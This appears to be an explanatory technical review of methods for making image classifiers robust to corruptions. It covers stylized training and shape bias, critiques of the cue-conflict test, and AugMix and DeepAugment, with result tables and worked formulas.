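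Training on stylized images raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 from 22% to 81%. The training images and the cue-conflict test images both came from style transfer, which could have favoured this network, so Geirhos and colleagues used a different, slower style transfer method for the test images to reduce that risk. They also ran a control without style transfer, using silhouettes cut out of texture photographs. The network trained on stylized images again chose shape more often than the ordinary one, but ordinary networks had a weaker texture bias on the silhouettes than on the cue-conflict images.

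### Clean accuracy and corruption error

The table gives ResNet-50 results from Geirhos and colleagues and from the AugMix paper, in which Hendrycks and colleagues repeated the experiment. The last five columns are averages of the individual corruption errors over each group and over the 12 non-noise corruptions. Lower is better throughout.

| Training images | Clean error (%) | mCE | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All but noise |
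|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 76.7 | 81.3 | 80.3 | 68.8 | 77.5 | 75.5 |
| Stylized | 39.8 | 77.3 | 72.2 | 86.1 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 78.5 |
| Both | 25.4 | 69.3 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 69.9 |
| Both, then ordinary | 23.3 | 73.8 | 76.8 | 77.9 | 67.2 | 74.2 | 73.1 |
| Ordinary (AugMix paper) | 23.9 | 80.6 | 80.3 | 84.0 | 76.8 | 81.8 | 80.8 |
| Both (AugMix paper) | 27.2 | 73.3 | 69.7 | 79.8 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 74.3 |

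Training on stylized images alone did not improve the mCE. It raised clean error by 16 points and made the network worse on blur. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that blur may have hurt more because paintings contain a lot of fine detail, which led the network to rely on sharp edges. The network still lost less accuracy to corruption than the ordinary one, since its mCE was about the same but its clean error was much higher.

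Training on both kinds of image worked much better. It lowered the mCE by 7.4 points and reduced error on 13 of the 15 corruptions, while zoom blur and brightness got slightly worse. Excluding the noise corruptions, the gain was still 5.6 points, about twice the 2.7 that Patch Gaussian achieved on the released files. AutoAugment gained 6.6 points on the same corruptions, so stylization was not unique in helping with them. But stylization used none of the test corruptions in training, and its benefits transferred far more widely than those of noise training.

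The original comparison was not quite fair to the ordinary network. Geirhos and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, then trained it for 45 more passes through a data set of twice the usual size. Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch and used a milder stylization, which by their account lowered the mCE by 0.6 points. Their gain was 7.3 points, almost the same as the original, so the head start does not explain it. The cost was higher, though, with clean error up by 3.3 points instead of 1.5. (They write that the original method pre-trained on ImageNet-C, which would have meant training on the test, but Geirhos and colleagues describe pre-training on ordinary ImageNet.)

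A final round of training on ordinary images removed the loss in clean accuracy. The resulting network, which Geirhos and colleagues named Shape-ResNet, had a slightly lower clean error than the ordinary one. Using it as the basis of an object detector also raised the score on the Pascal VOC detection benchmark from 70.7 to 75.1. But Shape-ResNet kept only 2.9 of the 7.4 points gained on corruptions.

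### Where the texture bias comes from

Further training on ordinary images can also undo the shape bias. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared the network trained only on stylized images, which had a shape bias of 81.4%, with a version later fine-tuned on ImageNet. The fine-tuned version had a texture bias of 79.7%, about the same as a network never trained on stylized images. If Shape-ResNet lost its shape bias too, shape bias cannot explain the robustness it kept. But Shape-ResNet had trained on both stylized and ordinary images before fine-tuning, so it may have behaved differently.

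Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked whether the architecture of CNNs favours texture. They trained networks from scratch on images whose shape and texture conflicted, using either the shape or the texture as the label. One set of images showed large letters made of small copies of another letter, so the two tasks differed only in scale. The networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones. CNNs can therefore learn shape readily, and the bias must come mainly from training on ImageNet.

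Part of the texture bias came from random cropping. The standard crop can keep as little as 8% of an image, which often cuts off an object's outline but leaves much of its surface. Using centre crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4% but lowered its accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%. Changing the architecture or the training objective had smaller effects.

Hermann and colleagues then added simple edits one after another. Each row in the table below includes the changes in the rows above it, and all values are percentages. The sketches are from ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the ImageNet classes.

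| Training | Shape bias | Shape correct | Texture correct | ImageNet accuracy | Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| + Gaussian blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| + Gaussian noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
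| + edits on more images | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| + longer training | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

A network can thus acquire a shape bias without training on any paintings, although accuracy on ordinary images falls as the bias grows. Accuracy on sketches, where texture is of little use, did not rise in step with shape bias. Colour distortion alone brought 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained on sketches, while shape bias was still only 25.8%. The last two steps raised shape bias from 48.7% to 62.2% but did not improve accuracy on sketches.

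### Separating shape bias from stylization

Geirhos and colleagues credited the gain in corruption robustness to the network's reliance on shape. But stylization both makes texture useless as a cue and makes the training images far more varied, and either effect could be responsible. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two by training on edge maps, which are white line drawings on black that an edge-detecting network extracts from the photographs. Edge maps contain shape and almost no texture, but they don't vary in style.

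They used 20 ImageNet classes and a small network, ResNet-18. Each network except the ordinary one trained first on altered images alone and then on altered and ordinary images together. All of them reached about 87% accuracy on clean images, so their accuracy on corrupted images can be compared directly. The middle columns of the table show how each network classified 100 cue-conflict images, and the formula above gives the shape bias from these counts.

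| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.7 |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.0 |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93 | 71.6 |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63 | 79.0 |

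Training with edge maps raised shape bias from 22% to 75% but lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 2.7 points. The most robust network, trained on blends that kept some of the photographs' natural texture, had the lowest shape bias of the five networks trained on altered images. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the variety of styles accounts for the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product. They suggest that the best training images differ greatly from one another but stay close to natural photographs.

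Their claim that the edge-map network is more shape-biased than the stylized one depends on how shape bias is measured. They base it on the number of shape answers, which was 46 for the edge-map network and 34 for the stylized one. The original formula reverses the order, giving the edge-map network 75% and the stylized one 94%, because the stylized network gave almost no texture answers. The edge-map network also lost more accuracy when images were cut into squares and shuffled, which supports their ordering. The main conclusion holds by either measure, because the edge-map network was clearly more shape-biased than the ordinary one and no more robust.

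The comparison has two other weaknesses. In the second stage of training, mistakes on edge maps counted a hundredth as much as mistakes on photographs, while mistakes on stylized photographs counted fully. Thin edges are also only one way to represent shape, and probably a fragile one, since noise adds false edges and blur removes real ones. The experiment shows that a higher shape bias is not enough to make a network robust, but another way of representing shape might still help. The small scale is less of a concern, because Mummadi and colleagues report similar findings with 200 classes and with larger networks, including ResNet-50.

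Paintings were also unnecessary, since styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well. The benefit seems to come more from the variety of styles than from anything special about art.

Mummadi and colleagues also examined which features an ordinary network has already learned. They froze nearly all of its weights and retrained only the scale and offset values in its normalization layers, which control how strongly each feature counts. Retraining on Gaussian blur raised accuracy on that blur from 43.0% to 77.3%. This breaks the rule against training on the test corruptions, but they did it to study the network, not to propose a method. The same retraining on stylized images raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. They concluded that ordinary training produces robust features and shape features but gives them little weight.

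Adversarial training can also increase shape bias without making networks more robust in general. Chen and colleagues found that it raised the average shape bias of three architectures from about 25% to 67%. They then tested each adversarially trained network and its ordinary counterpart on corrupted versions of images that both had classified correctly when clean. Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 56.9% to 48.8% for ResNet-50 and from 58.3% to 38.8% for GoogLeNet, but raised it from 35.1% to 44.9% for AlexNet. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 also recognized 22.3% of plain silhouettes, compared with 4.0% for the ordinary one, so the shape bias was not just an artefact of the cue-conflict images. Chen and colleagues caution that corruptions damage both shape and texture, so ImageNet-C scores alone cannot show what shape contributes.

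### Criticism of the cue-conflict test

All this work took for granted that ordinary CNNs have a texture bias. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, rejected that premise, with three objections to the cue-conflict test:

- The "textures" also contain colour and pieces of outline.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture's class takes up more of the image.
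- People answered by clicking on icons that were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

They also argued that a forced choice between two cues shows which is more conspicuous, not which a network needs on ordinary images. So they removed one cue at a time. Cutting the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the squares disrupts global shape, and a 6 by 6 grid disrupts local shape as well. Smoothing the image with a filter that preserves edges reduces texture, and converting it to grey removes colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 images in 16 categories, and this time the people chose from written names. The table shows what percentage of the accuracy on the original images remained after each change.

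| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, but their tests suppressed shape more than texture. By their measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in the image, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A network could therefore keep 80% of its accuracy after smoothing and still depend heavily on the remaining texture. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that suppression is incomplete and that shuffling adds artificial block edges.

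The disagreement is partly about terminology. Geirhos and colleagues counted a crowd of bottles as a texture and said that textures can contain local shapes, so the reliance on local shape that Burgert and colleagues describe can overlap with what the earlier paper called texture bias. Both papers found that an ordinary ResNet-50 depends more than people do on small-scale detail.

With the modern training recipe, ResNet-50 kept more than twice as much accuracy when local shape was disrupted, and Burgert and colleagues think stronger augmentation is a likely contributor. They also note that some augmentations, such as Cutout, resemble patch shuffling. As with ImageNet-C, some of the improvement may therefore come from training on images similar to the test images.

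In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticised both sides. They argued that Burgert and colleagues did not fully account for low-level texture and still relied on ratios. The second objection seems minor in that case, because every network started from at least 85% accuracy.

The problem is more serious for the cue-conflict test, where many answers match neither cue. Kim and colleagues report that, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes to choose from, CNNs identified the shape in only 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. Because shape bias is a ratio, a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%. Shape bias can therefore rise just because a network has become worse at texture. This concern applies to the stylized network of Mummadi and colleagues, which gained 23 shape answers but lost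 37 texture answers.

Kim and colleagues also asked 88 people to identify the cues. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the participants' agreement was 0.73 for the shapes in the cue-conflict set and 0.29 for the textures. The very high human shape bias may therefore be partly due to textures that people could not recognize. Their replacement test, REFINED-BIAS, shows shape and texture in separate images, using classes that both people and networks can recognize. It scores each cue by how high the network ranks the right class among all 1,000. CNNs identified 46% of its shapes and 63% of its textures.

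## AugMix, 2019

AugMix is meant to make a network more robust by varying its training images. Instead of style transfer, it uses simple edits such as rotating a photograph or reducing its number of colour levels. It applies several random chains of these edits, averages the results with the original photograph, and penalizes the network for giving different predictions on differently altered copies. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a method that would help with unforeseen corruptions, so they tried to keep the corruptions of ImageNet-C out of training.

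### Operations from AutoAugment

AugMix takes its operations from *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018), which trained a small controller network to propose augmentation policies. Each policy consisted of five pairs of operations, with a probability and a strength for every operation. A second network trained on images augmented with the policy, and its accuracy on held-out clean images was the controller's reward. After about 15,000 proposals, *AutoAugment* combined the five best policies into one with 25 pairs. The search took about 5,000 GPU hours for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet. The resulting policy raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 76.3% to 77.6%.

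The search did improve clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet had a clean error of 2.6% with the learned policy, compared with an average of 3.1% with random policies. The random policies did no better than Cutout alone.

AugMix drops the search and picks operations at random. Hendrycks and colleagues removed five of AutoAugment's 16 operations (contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout) because they might overlap with ImageNet-C. Contrast and brightness are themselves test corruptions, and sharpness blurs the image at low settings. Google's released code (2019) omits two more operations, inverting the whole image and blending it with another image, which leaves nine. The table gives their ranges at strength 3 out of 10, the code's default for CIFAR images.

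| Operation | Effect | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Autocontrast | Makes the darkest pixel black and the lightest white, and stretches the values between | Fixed |
| Equalize | Spreads brightness values more evenly over the scale | Fixed |
| Posterize | Keeps only the first few of the eight bits that encode each colour value | 3 or 4 bits |
| Solarize | Inverts all values above a threshold | Threshold of 180 to 254, out of 255 |
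| Rotate | Turns the image | Up to 8 degrees either way |
| Shear (horizontal and vertical, two operations) | Slants the image | Up to 9% |
| Translate (horizontal and vertical, two operations) | Shifts the image | Up to 3 of 32 pixels |

The choice of which operations to remove may have affected AutoAugment's results. When Yin and colleagues removed only brightness and contrast, AutoAugment lowered a Wide ResNet's average error on CIFAR-10-C by 8.9 points. Hendrycks and colleagues got a reduction of only 3.0 points with the shorter list. The experiments also differed in network size and in some of the corruptions, so the operations may not explain the whole gap. But the CIFAR-10 policy includes a pair that applies sharpness twice at settings that blur the image, and accuracy on Gaussian blur rose from 72.7% to 88.4% in Yin and colleagues' experiment, so removing sharpness seems a sensible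 precaution.

### Mixing the chains

For each training image *x*, AugMix builds an altered copy as follows:

1. Draw three weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ that add up to 1. They come from a Dirichlet distribution, whose default setting makes every way of dividing the total equally likely.
2. Draw three operations at random. Form a chain from the first one, the first two or all three, with equal probability, and give each operation a random strength.
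3. Apply the chain to the original image and multiply every pixel of the result by *w*₁.
4. Make two more chains in the same way, multiply their results by *w*₂ and *w*₃, and add the three images together.
5. Draw a number *m* between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution, which at its default setting makes all values equally likely.
6. Average the sum with the original image, giving the original the weight *m*.

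In one formula,

$$x_{\text{augmix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

Take a single pixel of a grey picture, with a value of 200 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Suppose that the first chain solarizes the picture with a threshold of 190, which inverts the pixel to 55. The second chain posterizes the picture to three bits, which rounds 200 down to 192. The third rotates and then shears it, and a darker part of the picture with a value of 90 lands in the pixel's place. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mixture of the chains is

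$$0.5\times55+0.3\times192+0.2\times90=103.1$$

If *m* is 0.6, the final value is 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 103.1, or about 161. Solarizing alone would have turned a light pixel dark, but here it only makes the pixel a somewhat darker grey.

Longer chains of operations make the training images more varied, but each operation is applied to an image that earlier ones have already changed, so distortions build up and the subject can become unrecognizable. AugMix limits each chain to three operations and gets further variety by mixing chains. Its nine operations can form 819 different chains, not counting variations in strength, and each image combines three of them with new weights. AutoAugment, by contrast, chooses among 25 pairs of operations with fixed strengths.

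The original photograph has an average weight of one half in the mixture, and each chain has an average weight of one sixth. However, *m* can be close to zero, which leaves little of the original. With the default distributions, a single altered version makes up more than half of the mixture in about 17% of images. In those cases, the mild strengths in the table limit how much the picture can change.

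Every part of the mixture comes from the same photograph, so the photograph's label still applies. Combining AugMix with Mixup, which blends different photographs, raised a Wide ResNet's error on CIFAR-10-C from 11.2% to 13.3%, possibly because so much blending makes some labels wrong.

### The consistency loss

AugMix makes two altered copies of each photograph and runs all three images through the network. For each image, the network outputs a probability for every class. Since the three images show the same subject, these predictions should agree. AugMix measures their disagreement with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let *p*₁ be the prediction for the original, *p*₂ and *p*₃ the predictions for the copies, and *M* the average of all three. Then

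$$\text{JS}(p_1;p_2;p_3)=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\text{KL}(p_i\,\|\,M),\qquad \text{KL}(p\,\|\,M)=\sum_{c}p(c)\ln\frac{p(c)}{M(c)}$$

where *c* runs over the classes. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when they are identical.

Suppose there are three classes, and the network predicts (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for the original and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) for the two copies. Their average *M* is (0.700, 0.167, 0.133). For the original,

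$$\text{KL}(p_1\,\|\,M)=0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.7}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.167}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.133}\approx0.027$$

The same calculation gives 0.055 and 0.030 for the copies, and the mean of the three is about 0.037 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). The penalty would be zero if the three predictions were identical, and it reaches its maximum of ln 3, about 1.10, when the network is certain of a different class each time. Because the penalty has an upper limit, a badly distorted copy can't dominate training, whereas it could with an ordinary KL divergence between two predictions.

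The full training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(p_1,y)+\lambda\,\text{JS}(p_1;p_2;p_3)$$

where 𝓛 is the usual classification loss for the correct label *y*, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the first class is correct in the example, the classification loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.223, and the total is 0.223 + 0.037λ. The label enters only through the original photograph. The altered copies influence the network only by pulling the three predictions together.

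Hendrycks and colleagues also tried the penalty with one altered copy, which worked less well than two, and with three, which worked only slightly better than two.

### Results on corrupted images

The table shows averages, in percent, over the four architectures in the CIFAR experiments. The second and third columns give average corruption error, and the last three give results from the stability and calibration tests described later. AutoAugment here excludes the operations that overlap with the test corruptions.

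| Training | Clean error, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Flip probability | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 5.4 | 29.0 | 55.6 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 23.0 |
| Cutout | 4.9 | 30.2 | 56.1 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 22.5 |
| CutMix | 5.0 | 30.3 | 55.5 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 19.6 |
| Mixup | 5.2 | 23.5 | 52.6 | 3.6 | 13.9 | 11.4 |
| AutoAugment | 5.0 | 26.0 | 52.5 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 17.4 |
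| Adversarial training | 17.3 | 27.2 | 55.2 | 2.2 | 11.0 | 11.9 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 12.5 | 38.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 8.5 |

AugMix reduced error on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% to 12.5%, while the next best method, Mixup, reached 23.5%. (The paper's introduction gives 28.4% and 12.4% for AugMix, but the figures used here are from its results table and match the average of the entries for the four architectures.) Every architecture improved by at least 15 percentage points, and error fell on every corruption at every severity, while clean error hardly changed.

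For ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with each method. Patch Uniform is Patch Gaussian with uniform noise, and random AutoAugment applies operations from AugMix's list at random without mixing. "Stylized" means training on both ordinary and stylized photographs. The noise and non-noise columns are averages of the individual corruption errors. Lower is better in every column.

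| Training | Clean error (%) | mCE | Noise | All but noise | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 23.9 | 80.6 | 80.3 | 80.8 | 57.2 |
| Patch Uniform | 24.5 | 74.3 | 68.3 | 75.8 | 45.3 |
| Random AutoAugment | 23.6 | 76.1 | 71.0 | 77.3 | 52.2 |
| AutoAugment | 22.8 | 72.7 | 69.7 | 73.4 | 51.7 |
| Stylized | 27.2 | 73.3 | 69.7 | 74.3 | 55.0 |
| AugMix | 22.4 | 68.4 | 66.0 | 69.1 | 37.4 |
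| AugMix and stylized | 25.2 | 64.9 | 61.3 | 65.8 | 38.9 |

AugMix lowered mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and reduced clean error by 1.5 points. It improved results on all 15 corruptions, and the gain was almost as large without the noise group, at about 12 points. Patch Uniform gained 12 points on noise but only 5 on the rest. Noise training had made results worse on fog and contrast, but AugMix lowered corruption error from 75 to 67 on fog and from 79 to 58 on contrast.

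A Fourier sensitivity map of the AugMix network on CIFAR-10 showed the same thing. The network remained robust to low-frequency waves and was far more robust than the ordinary network to middle- and high-frequency waves, on which the ordinary network's error exceeded 80%. Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, later added such waves to AugMix's training images and improved on its CIFAR results.

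The comparison with the ordinary network may slightly favor AugMix. Hendrycks and colleagues trained the AutoAugment and AugMix networks for 180 passes through the data and mention this only for those two methods, which suggests that the ordinary network had fewer. AugMix's mCE was 4.3 points lower than that of AutoAugment, which had the same number of passes, and its clean error was 0.4 points lower.

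Combining AugMix with style transfer lowered the mCE further. The paper's text gives the combined mCE as 64.1, but its table gives 64.9, which matches the average of the 15 corruption errors. The combination raised clean error by 2.8 points over AugMix alone and raised zoom blur error from 66 to 72. All of these tests used edited photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues did not test AugMix on renditions until 2020.

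### Prediction stability and calibration

A network can be right on average and still change its answer when an image barely changes. To measure this, Hendrycks and Dietterich had made ImageNet-P and CIFAR-10-P, which contain short videos of one picture under a gradually changing perturbation, such as increasing brightness. The flip probability is the chance that the predicted class differs between two neighbouring frames. For ImageNet-P, the flip rate is this probability divided by AlexNet's, just as mCE is based on errors divided by AlexNet's errors.

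AugMix lowered the flip probability on CIFAR-10-P from 4.3% to 1.6%, and the flip rate on ImageNet-P from 57.2 to 37.4. Adversarial training also made predictions stable on CIFAR-10, but it more than tripled the error on clean images. A network can be stable without being accurate, since one that gave every image the same label would never change its prediction.

Two of the ten perturbations in ImageNet-P, rotation and translation, are also AugMix operations. The average improvement on the other eight was also 20 points, so these two did not inflate the result. AutoAugment uses rotation and translation too, but it lowered the flip rate by only 5.5 points overall. AugMix's advantage is unsurprising because its consistency loss penalizes almost exactly what the test measures.

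Calibration is about whether a network's confidence matches its accuracy. Of all the predictions that a calibrated network makes with 70% confidence, 70% are correct. Write *C* for the confidence, *Y* for the correct class and *Ŷ* for the predicted class. The calibration error is

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_C\left[\big(\mathbb{P}(Y=\hat{Y}\mid C=c)-c\big)^2\right]}$$

If a network were always 90% confident but right only 70% of the time, its calibration error would be 20%. To estimate this error, Hendrycks and colleagues sorted predictions by confidence, split them into groups of 100, and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

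On CIFAR-10-C, the ordinary networks had a calibration error of 23.0%, compared with 8.5% for the AugMix networks. Mixup reduced the error to 11.4%, but its calibration on clean images was much worse than that of the ordinary networks. On ImageNet-C, AugMix combined with ensembling, which averages the predictions of several networks, made more mistakes as the corruptions became more severe, but its calibration error stayed nearly steady. Users could therefore still rely on its confidence to identify doubtful predictions.

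### What each component contributed

AugMix combines random operations, mixing and the consistency loss. Hendrycks and colleagues added these to a Wide ResNet in different combinations to separate their effects. The table shows average corruption error in percent.

| Training | Component tested | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | None | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| One random chain per image | Variety | 17.0 | 43.6 |
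| One random chain and consistency loss | Variety and consistency | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Mixed chains without consistency loss | Variety and mixing | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| Full AugMix | All three | 11.2 | 35.9 |

Random chains of augmentations alone brought 9.9 of the 15.7 points gained on CIFAR-10-C. Mixing and the consistency loss each helped further, with or without the other, and mixing helped more. The random chains did much better than AutoAugment's learned policy, which left the same network at 23.9% error. AutoAugment's search had improved clean accuracy, but on corrupted versions of these small images, varied augmentations helped more than a carefully chosen policy.

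This was not true on ImageNet, where random AutoAugment had an mCE of 76.1 and the learned policy 72.7. Random operations accounted for only 4.5 points of AugMix's 12.2-point improvement, so most of the gain must have come from mixing, the consistency loss and perhaps longer training. The paper has no equivalent breakdown for ImageNet. MosaicML, a company that makes software for training networks, found that AugMix without the consistency loss improved a ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet by only about 0.5 points, compared with 1.5 in the paper, and described the benefits in its experiments as limited.

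AugMix lengthens training because it runs three images through the network instead of one, though Hendrycks and colleagues describe the computational overhead as limited. siihwanpark's independent re-implementation, *AugMix-pytorch*, closely reproduced the gain on CIFAR-100-C, reducing error from 55.0% to 36.0%. Training took 100 minutes, compared with 30 for ordinary training and 50 for mixing without the consistency loss. MosaicML reported that preparing the mixed images could also become the bottleneck and make training 1.1 to 10 times as long, depending on the hardware and the network. AugMix still requires far less computation than AutoAugment if the policy search is included.

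### Overlap with the test corruptions

Hendrycks and colleagues avoided training on the test corruptions more strictly than the wording of the rule required. None of the nine operations shares a name with an ImageNet-C corruption, and none adds noise or applies a blur filter. But two of them, autocontrast and equalize, change an image's contrast, and AugMix's largest gain on ImageNet-C was on the contrast corruption, where error fell by 21 points. The second-largest gain was on motion blur, at 18 points.

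The remaining operations alone cannot explain these two gains, since Random AutoAugment used the same operations and improved by only 4 points on contrast and 2 on motion blur. Averaging may contribute, because adding up shifted and partly inverted copies of a picture tends to soften its edges and lower its contrast. In 2021, Mintun and colleagues examined how closely such images resemble the test corruptions.

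The separation also depends on which version of AugMix a researcher uses. The default version in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, includes brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness operations, which Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out. ImageNet-C scores from models trained with this default are therefore not comparable with theirs.

Test corruptions can influence a method's design even when they are excluded from its training images. To show that AugMix needs little tuning, Hendrycks and colleagues varied settings such as the number of chains, their length and the mixing distribution, and scored each version on ImageNet-C, although they could have used the four validation corruptions. They also used ImageNet-C scores to choose a milder stylization, though this choice helped a competing method. The paper does not present the comparisons as how they picked AugMix's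 settings, and since the mCE changed little between versions, picking the best one would have gained little. Even so, the 15 corruptions were not strictly held out, because that would require that nobody consult them while designing a method.

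## DeepAugment and ImageNet-R, 2020

AugMix applies a short list of hand-designed edits, such as rotating and posterizing. In the 2020 paper *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues introduced DeepAugment, which alters images with neural networks instead. For each training photograph, DeepAugment randomly scrambles parts of a network that would normally return a close copy of its input, then passes the photograph through it.

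The same paper introduced ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet objects. People made these renditions for their own purposes, whereas ImageNet-C consists of ordinary test photographs edited by a program. Researchers could therefore use ImageNet-R to test whether training on altered photographs also helps models recognize other kinds of images.

### How DeepAugment distorts an image

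DeepAugment uses two existing networks that take in an image and produce another. CAE, a compression autoencoder, squeezes an image into fewer numbers and rebuilds it from them. EDSR, a super-resolution network, turns a coarse image into a more detailed one. According to the pseudocode that Hendrycks and colleagues published, the method works as follows:

1. Load one network's trained weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes. Apply a random selection of distortions to them, such as setting weights to zero, reversing their signs, transposing them or running a filter over them.
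2. Feed in a photograph. After each layer, also distort the activations, which are the numbers that the layer passes on. For example, flip them, or reverse the signs of a random subset.
3. Save the output image with the photograph's label.
4. Move on to the next photograph. With a probability of 5%, reload the original weights and draw new distortions for them. Otherwise keep the current ones.
5. Do the same with the other network, and train the classifier on the distorted images together with the ordinary photographs.

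One set of weight distortions therefore lasts for about 20 photographs on average, while the activations get new distortions for every photograph.

A filter in an early layer might give a value of +5 where a light area meets a dark one, and later layers use this value to draw the edge. Reversing the signs of the filter's weights changes the value to −5, and setting the weights to zero changes it to 0 (ignoring any constant the layer adds). The later layers then draw the edge wrongly or not at all. The effect depends on what is in the photograph, whereas a rotation by 8 degrees moves the pixels of every image in the same way.

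Hendrycks and colleagues did not choose the distortions carefully, but they report that the distorted images still show their subjects. They also report that these images vary far more than rotated photographs do. The classifier's clean error fell slightly, from 23.9% to 23.3%. It would probably have risen if the distortions had often made the labels wrong.

### Noise2Net

DeepAugment saves its distorted images before training begins, so the classifier sees the same ones in every pass through the data. Making new ones during training would be awkward because the classifier trains on small batches, and a distorted network would apply the same weights to every image in a batch.

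Noise2Net, a variant of DeepAugment, avoids this problem. It uses a small network with random weights that nobody has trained. The network consists of four blocks, each of which computes

$$\text{Block}(x)=x+\varepsilon\, f_\Theta(x)$$

Here *x* is the block's input, *f* is a group of convolutional layers with random weights Θ, and ε sets the strength of the distortion. Because each block adds to its input, the final output is the original photograph plus ε times the sum of the four outputs of *f*. Hendrycks and colleagues drew new weights and a random ε between 0.375 and 0.75 for each batch. They also changed the size and spacing of the filters after every pass through the data.

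To distort each image in a batch differently, they stacked the images into one large input and used grouped convolutions, which apply separate filters to separate parts of the input. This gave each image its own random filters while still letting the computer process the whole batch at once.

### Results on ImageNet-C

The table shows the 2020 results for a ResNet-50. The last two columns are averages of the individual corruption errors, which the paper gives as whole numbers. Lower is better in every column.

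| Training | Clean error (%) | mCE | Noise | All but noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 23.9 | 76.7 | 81.7 | 75.7 |
| Speckle noise | 24.2 | 68.3 | 51.0 | 72.8 |
| Stylized and ordinary images | 25.4 | 69.3 | 67.0 | 69.9 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 65.3 | 67.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepAugment, EDSR only | 23.5 | 64.0 | 55.7 | 66.3 |
| DeepAugment, CAE only | 23.2 | 67.0 | 60.0 | 68.3 |
| DeepAugment, both networks | 23.3 | 60.4 | 48.7 | 63.2 |
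| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 53.6 | 45.0 | 55.8 |

DeepAugment lowered mCE by 16.3 points and reduced error on all 15 corruptions. Nearly three quarters of its lead over AugMix came from the noise corruptions. With those excluded from the average, DeepAugment's reduction was 12.5 points and AugMix's was 10.8.

DeepAugment adds no noise to its training images, but it did slightly better on the noise corruptions than training on speckle noise. A study of style transfer suggests a possible reason. Lin, van Zuijlen and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?*, trained classifiers on photographs that a network had repainted in the styles of various artists. On a dataset of materials such as wood and glass, this raised accuracy on noisy images from 43.7% to 61.9%. Accuracy fell back to 45.8% when they filtered the highest frequencies out of the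 repainted images, a change that people hardly notice. Almost all of the protection against noise therefore came from faint high-frequency patterns that the style transfer network left in its output. The effect was weaker on their second dataset. DeepAugment's images also come from neural networks, so they may contain similar patterns, but Lin and colleagues did not test DeepAugment.

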